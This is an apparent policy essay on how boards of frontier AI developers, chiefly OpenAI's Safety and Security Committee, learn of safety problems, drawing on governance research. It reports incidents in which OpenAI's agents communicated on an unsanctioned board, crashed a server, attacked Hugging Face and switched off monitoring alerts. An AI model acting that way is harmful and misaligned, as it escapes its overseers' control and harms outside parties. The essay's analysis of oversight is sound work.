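For the strict board, the part in square brackets is −2. If *F* is 10, which is as bad for him as losing control, he talks once *q* is above one in six. A strict board can therefore be well informed even if its independent source doesn't catch everything, but only if the directors are willing to punish concealment. If *F* is zero, he stays quiet as before, and the board learns only what the independent source catches.

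The second source must also be hard for the chief executive to shut off. And this calculation doesn't help with bad news that he hasn't heard himself, perhaps because his subordinates made the same calculation about telling him.

### Routes around the chief executive

#### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. The proposal uses a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors that divides risk management into three "lines". At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and run models, and the second would be the risk and compliance specialists who support and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line, and it checks whether the other two work as the company thinks they do.

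Auditing differs from testing a model. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations" in the Hugging Face incident, according to Not For Private Gain. A tester may never ask whether the monitors are running, whereas an auditor would ask for a list of evaluations and check whether the monitors ran on each one. Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers.

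He acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses the practical choices, including how much technical information auditors should see, how to combine independence with secrecy when choosing who does the work, and how often to audit. Frequency matters a lot because a yearly audit could easily have missed the whole Hugging Face episode.

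At OpenAI, an audit team might also report to the wrong board. The restructuring agreements require the public benefit corporation's board to have an audit and risk committee, but the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the Foundation. If auditors followed the usual practice and reported only to the audit committee, the safety committee would depend on that committee to pass the report on.

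#### Committee staff and direct access to researchers

The SSC's members all have other jobs, and the Foundation has no known staff to help them oversee the PBC. By September 2026, the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had no chief executive, according to Not For Private Gain. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so the committee seems to have a good basis for requesting them.

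The Hugging Face investigation shows why part-time directors need help. OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours. Three outside researchers, two of them from the testing organisation METR, spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers warned that these agents had much worse judgment than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

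Even two or three permanent staff could keep a list of unanswered questions and compare each summary with the test results behind it. The committee should hire them itself, because someone on loan from the PBC may expect to return there and would then have to consider how her old managers will react to her questions.

Directors can also talk to researchers without an executive in the room. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had often asked for more information or data before a final review, but directors can ask for missing data only if they know it exists. So meeting the person who ran the tests is useful mainly for asking questions such as what that person would have put in the summary.

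#### Employees who come forward

An employee who thinks her manager has buried a warning needs a way to reach the directors without going through him. A company can legally set one up, but employees will use it only if they expect to keep their jobs and money. In 2024 OpenAI removed contract terms that had required employees to stay silent and had allowed the company to revoke stock options it had already granted. Altman said he wanted people to feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

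Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company used a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible. Even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about the reason, employees who believe him will think carefully before they contact a director.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These organisations can give the board information that doesn't depend on managers' summaries, though managers still control much of what the organisations see.

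Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

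The SSC's role is clearest in the terms of Transluce's assessment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The public will get less, because OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For those models, the committee may be the report's most important reader.

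Transluce's disputes over access or redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. If they remain unresolved, Transluce can approach the committee directly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on oversight and dispute resolution for the whole programme, so the other assessors may well have a similar route. Goodfire seems the least likely to tell directors something that managers would rather they didn't hear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

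Even with a good route to the committee, assessors can tell it only what they have been able to find out. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Transluce is taking no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for the company to refuse without a good reason.

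The limits on conversations may matter most for a board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such programmes exist yet. Still, an engineer who fears her managers is unlikely to use a channel that alerts them.

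Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is fairly sensible for a public report, since a casual remark may be wrong, but it would be a bad rule for reports to the SSC, which may need to hear such remarks. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is also sensible for public reports but not for reports to the SSC, because publishing a weakness too early can help attackers, while telling the committee about it does not.

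### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Not For Private Gain pieced together much of what employees had known by the time OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | Agents began using an unsanctioned message board on May 12. A team noticed agents communicating as early as that month but did not understand the significance. |
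| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server. Staff patched it and resumed the evaluations. |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. |

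In May, OpenAI staff seem to have had only an observation they could not interpret, rather than a warning to pass on. By June 27, responders knew enough to consider stopping the evaluation, but they decided against it. Such a decision is easy to leave out of a report because nothing changes. If OpenAI had required staff to tell the SSC within 48 hours whenever anyone considered stopping a test because of what the agents were doing, the committee would have heard by June 29, nearly two weeks before the attack.

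The server crash on July 4 was another chance to alert the committee. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that some people had come to see such events as normal and were therefore unlikely to report them.

As of September 2026, it was not public whether the SSC had played any part in these decisions or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, but that shows only that it was involved afterwards. The reporting failed if nobody told the committee about the events of June and early July, but if managers told it and it let the evaluations resume, the reporting worked and the committee's judgment was at fault. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as staff discovered each incident,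 and what the committee did in response.

The lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16 may reveal some of this, since the OpenAI Foundation is a defendant alongside the PBC. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

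Anywhere from none to all of the incidents could have reached the SSC. Eighty raw reports would be a lot for part-time directors to read, so somebody would have to sort them. If managers sort them, the committee again relies on managers' judgment.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If staff missed the signs, a board would need to provide better monitoring and more time to investigate, but if staff ignored them, it would need a rule that leaves them no choice. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent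 effort" to address the problem.

Some warnings may now disappear before any employee sees them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A committee that hears of no alerts therefore cannot assume that there were no incidents.

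### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni was also involved in it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's investigation confirmed that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further but has not publicly explained how. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

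The researchers dispute this. A week after the dismissals, they wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted in line with OpenAI's mission and "within the working norms of the time". They also deny being the source of a leak to the news site The Information. According to Mowshowitz, they believe OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext for dismissing them over their safety advocacy.

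The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A developer has good reasons, including safety, to guard information about its models, and an employee who is right about the risks can still break an important rule. Privacy and employment law may keep the company from giving details, but without those details, other employees cannot tell what the three did wrong or how to avoid doing it themselves.

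This uncertainty could discourage staff from reporting concerns upward more than a strict rule that everyone understands would. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made people they used to work with afraid to speak. That is plausible, although they are hardly neutral and nobody has measured the effect. Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Colleagues who saw him leave soon afterwards may conclude that his posts were the reason, even if they had nothing to do with it.

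An engineer with an ambiguous finding is the person most likely to stay silent. If she were certain of a disaster, she might risk her job to report it. But if she has a strange result that is probably a bug, she has little to gain by raising it, and she could lose a good deal if she has misunderstood the rules. The messages of May 2026 were a strange result of this kind.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. A better test is whether OpenAI sets the clear rules the letter requested on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could also use those rules to let any employee take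 any safety information to the SSC without asking permission or telling a manager.

The committee can also look into the dismissals itself by reading the investigation file and interviewing the three researchers separately from the managers who dismissed them. It could ask for notice before the company dismisses anyone else who works on safety. Managers could still dismiss people who leak secrets, but they would have to explain their reasons to directors, who might want to hear from the employee first.

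## When directors raise concerns and when they stay silent

A director who learns of a worrying test result still has to decide what to do about it. The mildest step is to ask about it privately, perhaps by phoning the head of testing before a meeting. She can also ask managers for more data without committing herself to opposing the release. If she objects in the meeting, her colleagues will know where she stands, but she can still vote for the release. If she votes against it or abstains, the minutes will show it. She can resign, but then she loses her say in what the company does next.

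Outsiders usually learn of a director's objections only when the director resigns, because American companies do not have to disclose how their directors vote. Voting records would also leave out most of what directors do. A board that approves everything unanimously may be careless, or it may have dealt with its objections before the vote.

### What board minutes show

For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the minutes of eleven Israeli companies, each for one year between 2007 and 2009. The government owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two. The uncensored minutes recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The table gives averages across the companies, mostly from the working paper version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011).

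| Form of concern | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Private question | Unknown, since minutes cover only meetings |
| Request for more information or an update | 8% of issues discussed |
| Stated objection | Common before votes, but the researchers did not count them |
| Board decision wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Split vote among directors | 3.3% of decisions |
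| Resignation | The researchers did not report a rate |

Boards also took the initiative on 8.1% of issues, for example by rewriting a policy that managers had asked them to approve. On about 19% of issues, or roughly 470, the board asked for information, took an initiative, or declined to follow the chief executive. Fewer than 40 of these can have been decisions against him. Not all of the rest were concerns, since directors sometimes ask for information out of curiosity. Still, counting only the votes would make these boards look much more passive than they were.

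Directors often disagreed during a discussion and then voted with the majority anyway. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that wanted to cut the annual budget substantially. One told the chief executive to draw up a new budget. At the other, the chief executive said he considered the intervention close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget. Paul Kruse's threat to resign had much the same effect at Blue Bell. A chief executive who treats a three-month delay as a judgment on himself can make directors choose between dropping their objection and starting a fight over his job.

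Directors can delay a decision with much less conflict by asking for data. Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans. One board accepted a single total from the chief executive, who did not explain what it included. The other received detailed costs but asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. It approved the plan only at its next meeting, after getting answers. At an AI developer, a similar request could delay a launch by weeks without anyone voting against it.

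Managers presented the boards with a single option 99% of the time. Directors did not always want a choice either. When people inside and outside one company disagreed about the assumptions behind its accounts, the directors refused to pick between two versions and told the parties to agree on one. They took a position only after several months of dispute. A safety committee could easily make the same mistake. If the testers think a model is dangerous and the product team thinks it is safe, the committee may learn more from hearing the argument than from reading a text that both sides can accept.

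The exact rates are hard to apply to AI developers because these eleven companies were set up differently. Government ministers appointed the directors, who received $185 to $350 per meeting. The researchers expected better-paid directors elsewhere to be more active. The chief executive attended nearly every meeting but could not be a director, whereas Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both have votes on their companies' boards.

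### Why directors stay silent

Directors sometimes stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately share a doubt, but each believes the others do not, because nobody has said anything. Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of a nonprofit called PEERS, whose board was going along with a plan to break the law. When one member finally said she was uncomfortable, several others quickly agreed with her. But the turmoil that followed between her and the other members started the decline that ended PEERS.

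Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies. They argue that pluralistic ignorance helps explain why boards at companies with poor results stick with a failing strategy. Directors who underestimate how many colleagues share their worries are less likely to mention them.

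Directors seem particularly prone to taking reassurance from each other's calm in safety reviews, because the evidence is often ambiguous and many of them cannot judge it alone. A banker who feels uneasy about a test result may see that the AI researcher on the board is calm and conclude that there is nothing to worry about, even though she may be calm only because nobody else seems concerned.

Chief executives can be misled too. *Set up for a Fall*, which drew on surveys of American chief executives, other senior managers and directors between 2001 and 2007, found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when results were poor. The poor results could then continue, which may have made their dismissal more likely. A director who keeps her doubts to herself may therefore not be helping the chief executive.

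#### Shunning and selection

Directors may also stay quiet because they have seen others treated coldly for speaking up. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, surveyed directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies. When directors had taken part in any of four kinds of governance change that gave a board more control over its managers, people on their other boards became more distant. *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (Westphal and Stern, 2006) reports that colleagues invited these directors to fewer informal meetings, asked for their advice less often, and were less likely to build on their comments.

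The treatment was worse for directors of low or middling status in the corporate elite. Directors who had recently experienced it were less likely to take part in such changes again. Westphal and Khanna found the same effect among directors who had experienced it only indirectly, so companies can deter directors without shunning everyone who takes part. Pressure from large investors had not weakened these sanctions and may have strengthened them, as corporate leaders united in response.

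The study did not cover objections to unsafe products, which other executives might forgive more easily than an attack on managers' autonomy. But a chief executive who has just had to delay a launch may not see much difference. Reed Hastings probably has enough standing to withstand some disapproval from other executives. Paul Christiano has less standing among corporate directors, but he has no known seats on other company boards where people could shun him. He depends more on the good opinion of AI researchers, many of whom work for developers.

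Some directors were already deferential when they joined the board. Westphal and Stern found that senior managers who flattered their chief executive, agreed with his opinions and did him favours were more likely to get seats on other boards where he was a director, or on boards connected to those. Managers from ethnic minorities or without elite backgrounds had to do more of this for the same chance of a seat. Appointing people from more varied backgrounds may therefore do little for independence if they still need a chief executive's recommendation. This is a good reason to have someone else choose directors, as Anthropic does for the four seats its trust fills.

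#### The risk of losing the seat

In Warther's (1998) economic model, as Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe it, directors avoid open disagreement because a director who signals that the chief executive or his project is bad may lose her seat or be punished in some other way. Boards therefore nearly always vote with management. The threat is real at AI developers, since three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 soon lost their seats.

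A much simpler calculation than Warther's shows how this fear and pluralistic ignorance reinforce each other. Suppose a director gains *B* if her objection persuades the majority and loses *E* if it fails and costs her the seat. If she thinks the chance of persuading them is *p*, she speaks when

*pB > (1 − p)E*, or *p > E/(B + E)*

Suppose losing her seat would be three times as bad for a director as winning the argument would be good. She then needs to be more than 75% sure of winning before she speaks. If her true chance is 80%, because most of her colleagues share her doubt, but she believes it is 40%, she stays silent. To get her to speak without correcting that belief, the company would have to make losing the seat less than two-thirds as bad for her as winning is good. Telling her what her colleagues think seems much easier.

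Fear of losing their seats can't be the whole explanation, however. The Israeli directors were appointed by ministers, and their reappointment did not in practice depend on their performance, yet they too rarely voted against the chief executive. They may have agreed with him, or they may have found open conflict unpleasant. A model by Nadya Malenko suggests another possibility, that directors work harder to share what they know before a vote because they want to avoid splitting it, so a unanimous vote can follow a good discussion. The minutes partly support this, since directors often disagreed before votes, but some gave in without having been persuaded.

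### How one director can change the outcome

In a hypothetical example, seven directors all privately doubt that a model is ready for release, but each will say so only after enough others have spoken. Two of them need to hear from one other director first, and the other five need to hear from 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody speaks, and the minutes record unanimous approval.

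If a director who is willing to object alone replaces one of the two who need one other person to object first, all seven end up objecting. The new director speaks, the director who still needs one person joins her, and those two are enough for the third. The rest follow one at a time.

The two boards are almost equally cautious. On average, directors on the first need 3.1 others to speak before they do, and directors on the second need 3.0. Making directors braver on average may not get any of them to speak. If the most timid director on the first board needed one other person instead of six, the average would fall to 2.4, but the board would still be silent because every director would be waiting for someone else to speak first.

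A small change can also stop the objections partway. Suppose the director on the second board who needed two others to speak first now needs three. The first two directors object, and the rest stay silent. An outsider would probably conclude that five directors were satisfied with the model, although all seven had doubts.

Larger boards are more likely to include someone who will speak first. In the Israeli minutes, each additional director at a meeting made a decision against the chief executive about 20% more likely and a split vote about 28% more likely. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also note that coordination becomes harder as boards grow, so adding directors is not a very good way to get someone to object.

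### Do newcomers or veterans object more?

China has the best records of when directors raise concerns, because its securities regulator has required listed companies since 2004 to disclose which independent directors dissented, on what, and why. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every case from 2004 to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. There were 859 such proposals, from about 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented at all during the period, and in most cases the dissenter was alone.

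Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, because directors at bad companies have more to object to, which would make comparisons across companies misleading. They used the 721 proposals on which at least one independent director dissented and at least one approved. An independent director had a 34.1% chance of dissenting on these proposals.

Chinese independent directors serve three-year terms and may serve only two at the same company. Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second. The researchers' explanation is that first-term directors want managers to support their reappointment, while second-term directors can't be reappointed. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the time a director had spent on boards in the same industry, which made no significant difference. This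 doesn't rule out experience as an explanation, because second-term directors also know their own company better, and time spent elsewhere in the industry doesn't measure that.

The gap disappears when the comparison includes similar companies without any dissent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers bring fewer dubious proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. A director known for asking about cyberattacks may stop a risky launch months before it reaches the agenda, and voting records would not show it.

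Chinese directors reach their term limit after six years, well before the ten-year peak that Huang and Hilary found for average board tenure in the United States, so we can learn little from the Chinese results about directors who have served for fifteen years and become friends with the managers. But directors dissented less when they had a social tie to the company's leaders, such as having worked for the same employer or attended the same university at about the same time, which suggests that friendship matters. Dissent was also more common on boards that mixed newer and longer-serving members, perhaps because people who join at the same time find it easier to agree.

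#### Career stage and occupation

Younger directors dissented more, presumably because they had longer careers ahead in which to benefit from a good reputation. On the same proposal, a director ten years older than a colleague was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to dissent. Nearly all of this difference came from directors who were already well known. Among those whom major newspapers had recently mentioned, a director ten years older was 22.5 percentage points less likely to dissent, from a baseline of 45.6%. Age made almost no difference among directors with no seats on other boards.

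Lawyers were by far the most likely to dissent. Chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely, possibly because they sympathised with managers. This is a little worrying for OpenAI, where at least four of the eight outside directors on the PBC's board run other companies (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince).

*Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* argues that directors with many connections to other boards should monitor better, because they hear more and have reputations to protect. But Westphal and Khanna's findings suggest that such directors can also be shunned on more boards.

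#### What happened to the dissenters

| Outcome | Dissenters | Other independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointed | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left the board before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| New seats elsewhere within three years | 0.15 more than colleagues on the same board | – |

Some directors lost their seats because they dissented, but dissenters also gained slightly more seats elsewhere. The risk of leaving early fell mostly on younger and less well-known directors. Little-known directors also accounted for the gain in new seats, perhaps because objecting publicly made them better known.

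Dissent also gave directors some legal protection. When regulators punished a company, they also penalised 43.9% of the independent directors involved, but dissenting on the matter reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. This estimate is fairly uncertain, and regulators tended to treat directors on the same board alike when at least one of them had objected.

Another study of Chinese directors, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, found that vigilant directors tended to lose more directorships and received no reward in the long run, even though investors seemed to value their monitoring. It suggests that Chinese companies may prefer directors who are easy to manage. Both studies show that a director who objects can lose her seat, but they differ on whether she is rewarded later, so the modest gain of 0.15 seats is hard to rely on.

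Fear of punishment can also push directors to speak up. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese independent directors voted against management more often after regulators had penalised a director they knew from another board for negligence. The effect lasted a long time. A working paper version by Ding and colleagues found that it was stronger when the two directors shared a professional background or gender.

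### How far the Chinese results carry over

Chinese companies went ahead with 92% of the proposals on which independent directors dissented, which isn't surprising because those directors were usually a minority on the board. The dissent mainly influenced people outside the boardroom. Newspapers wrote several times as much about the company and the disputed issue, its shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market, and banks lent it less. The regulator almost always opened an investigation.

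At an American AI developer, a director's dissent would not automatically become public or lead a regulator to follow up. If Christiano voted against a release in the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, the public might never find out, and he would have much less chance than a Chinese director of gaining a reputation from his vote. However, two or three allies on OpenAI's safety committee may be able to stop the launch themselves, while a Chinese director who objects can mainly warn others.

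Penalties are also a weaker motive in the United States. Jiang and colleagues note that the Securities and Exchange Commission rarely takes action against outside directors, and private oversight suits seldom succeed.

Only 14% of the Chinese independent directors were executives of other companies, compared with about half in the United States. The researchers infer that Chinese directors depend less on chief executives' goodwill. If they are right, objecting could do more harm to an American director's career. Most of the Chinese disputes were also about investments, accounts, appointments or deals with related parties, in which a powerful shareholder might be taking money from small ones. Directors may find it easier to object to apparent theft than to a safety test result that nobody fully understands.

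Dissent seems to be rare outside China too, given the low rates in Israel. Career incentives probably matter in other countries as well, since directors everywhere have to consider who decides their next job. An AI developer could apply the finding about second terms by giving each member of its safety committee a single long, non-renewable term. Members would then have no reason to please whoever controls reappointment, although they might still want seats on other boards.

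### Meeting practices that could help

None of these studies tested a particular way of running a meeting, so the evidence for the practices below is indirect. It is mostly what the research suggests about why people keep quiet.

**Sessions without executives.** The Israeli chief executives attended nearly every meeting, and the one who faced budget cuts could answer the directors on the spot. At another company, the directors concluded among themselves that the chief executive was wrong for the job, and some of them told him so. This took them many months, and by then he had stopped reporting the operating figures because they looked so bad.

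A private session works best when it is on every agenda. If directors have to request one, the chief executive will know that something is wrong. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei would both have to leave, and because Daniela Amodei chairs the board, another director would have to lead the discussion. The remaining directors would also lose the people best able to answer technical questions, though they could bring in the person who ran the tests for part of the session. They would still be talking in front of one another, and any of them might repeat the conversation to the chief executive.

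A board can assign one director to make the best case against a release. This gives her permission to object, makes it harder for colleagues to hold the objection against her, and ensures that somebody goes first. But the others know she was assigned to object, so they can't infer from her objection what she believes. In the example with seven directors, the one who will object only if someone else does may not count the assigned critic. The role is probably better for uncovering problems than for revealing how many people are worried about them. It would help if the critic had a week with the test data and could question staff, because a director who gets the assignment in the meeting can only improvise.

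Anonymous polling before discussion deals with pluralistic ignorance most directly. If the seven silent directors had written down their views before anyone spoke, each would have learned from the results that six colleagues also had doubts, which is enough for even the most timid of them to speak up.

The poll should come before discussion because people start adjusting their views as soon as a respected colleague speaks. A question such as "How likely is this model to cause serious harm in its first three months?" would also be more useful than a yes or no question, since it would separate mild unease from alarm. But anonymity is hard to preserve in a small group. If a committee of four returns three low estimates and one high one, everybody will guess that the high one came from the security specialist. Directors may also worry about the record, since minutes showing that most of the board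 expected trouble and then approved the release would be awkward in a lawsuit. The company's lawyers may prefer that nobody keep the results.

Having the chair speak last takes no extra work and stops directors from simply agreeing with the chair. It will help less when managers have already recommended a release, because everyone knows what the chief executive wants. The newest member could speak first, since she has not yet heard the others, but she may be reluctant, because first-term directors in China took fewer risks. Speaking first may be easier for her if everyone has already sent in a short written opinion.

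If managers ask the directors to approve a release in writing, a lone objector can force a meeting by refusing to sign. She doesn't need to say that the model is dangerous, only that she wants to discuss it.

### False alarms and objections for show

More objections are not always better, because they can also delay safe releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 releases have a serious hidden flaw. A careful director objects to four of those five, but also to 19 of the 95 safe releases (20%). Only four of her 23 objections are right. If each objection delays a launch by two weeks, the company catches four flawed releases but delays safe ones by a total of 38 weeks.

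A director whose objections turn out to be wrong about five times out of six may still do much more good than harm by raising them if a dangerous model could help someone shut down a power grid, but may not if the worst outcome is a week of embarrassing headlines. Either way, her colleagues may stop listening. She can protect her credibility by asking for data before she objects. If two days of extra testing clear up most of the false alarms, she can save her formal objections for the releases that still worry her.

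Meeting practices that make speaking easier can also spread mistakes. In the threshold example, six directors spoke because others had spoken. All seven had their own doubts, but the same sequence could occur if only the first director had doubts and the rest were following her. The chair would then hear seven objections that all depend on one person's reading of a chart. Asking directors to write down their reasons separately before the discussion would help show how many had reached the conclusion by themselves.

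Some directors may object mainly to protect themselves. The Chinese findings show why this can be attractive, because a dissenting vote reduced the director's risk of a penalty and the proposal nearly always passed anyway. A director at an AI developer could vote against every risky release, knowing she would be outvoted, and have a clean record if one of them went wrong. Her colleagues would learn to discount her votes, even when her concern was sincere.

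Colleagues can't judge a director's motives from a single vote, but her earlier behaviour may help. If she asked for a specific test a month before the launch, explained which result would satisfy her, and voted against the launch because nobody ran the test, they have good reason to take her objection seriously.

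## Safety committees and the power to delay a release

A director who wants one more test before a launch is more likely to get it if she sits on a committee whose job is to ask for such tests. A full board has little time for safety. If it meets for six hours each quarter and divides the time equally among ten subjects, safety gets 36 minutes. A safety committee that meets for three hours a month has nine hours a quarter, enough to read the test results and question the people who produced them.

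A committee also makes it clear who is responsible, so staff with concerns and reporters know which director to contact. According to an Associated Press profile carried by the Bangladeshi agency UNB, California's agreement with OpenAI names only two people: Attorney General Rob Bonta and Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Like any division of a board's work, a safety committee makes the other directors less attentive to the subject, and three or four people may in effect decide for everyone. This does most harm when a director outside the committee knows something useful. A director who runs a bank might know that banks need six weeks to patch a flaw that a new model can find in an hour, but she won't mention it if nobody tells her what the model can do. A committee can reduce the problem by reporting its doubts to the full board along with its decision.

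### What strong risk functions did at American banks

The closest large-scale evidence comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) and built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Most of the index's components cover whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest concern the board's risk committee, including how experienced and active it was.

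The study's main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies that scored higher on the index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

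This helps explain why Minton and colleagues found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. Expertise seems to make a bank safer when the experts' job is to limit risk and they have enough standing to do it.

The study can't show that a board committee alone would have much effect, because the index combines measures of the committee and the risk officer. A cautious bank may also both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully, so the bank's caution could explain results attributed to the officer. Using the previous year's score rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation but not this possibility. Banks also have decades of data on how often loans go bad. AI developers lack comparable data, so a chief risk officer at one would have to argue about harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

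After the financial crisis, American regulators acted on imperfect evidence and required large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee, with an independent chair and at least one member who had managed risk at a large financial firm. The chief risk officer must report to both that committee and the chief executive. Frontier AI developers in the United States face no equivalent rule.

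### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member, so the chief executive was helping to review his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general made the committee's authority a condition of the company's restructuring. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing the committee to five members if nobody has left.

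If all five members vote, Kolter and Christiano need at least one of the other three, who also sit on the PBC's board, to stop a release. But under Delaware's default rule, three members would be a quorum and two of those three could decide, so attendance might matter a good deal. Outsiders cannot check whether the default applies, because OpenAI has not published the unanimous written consent in which the Foundation's board defined the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release it.

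#### From the internal review to the committee

A model passes through three sets of hands before its release, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, explains:

1. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards.
2. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
3. The SSC can step in. It can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

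The last clause in the third step is the strongest part of the arrangement because it lets the committee decide that the tests were the wrong ones. Without it, managers could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed the tests they chose.

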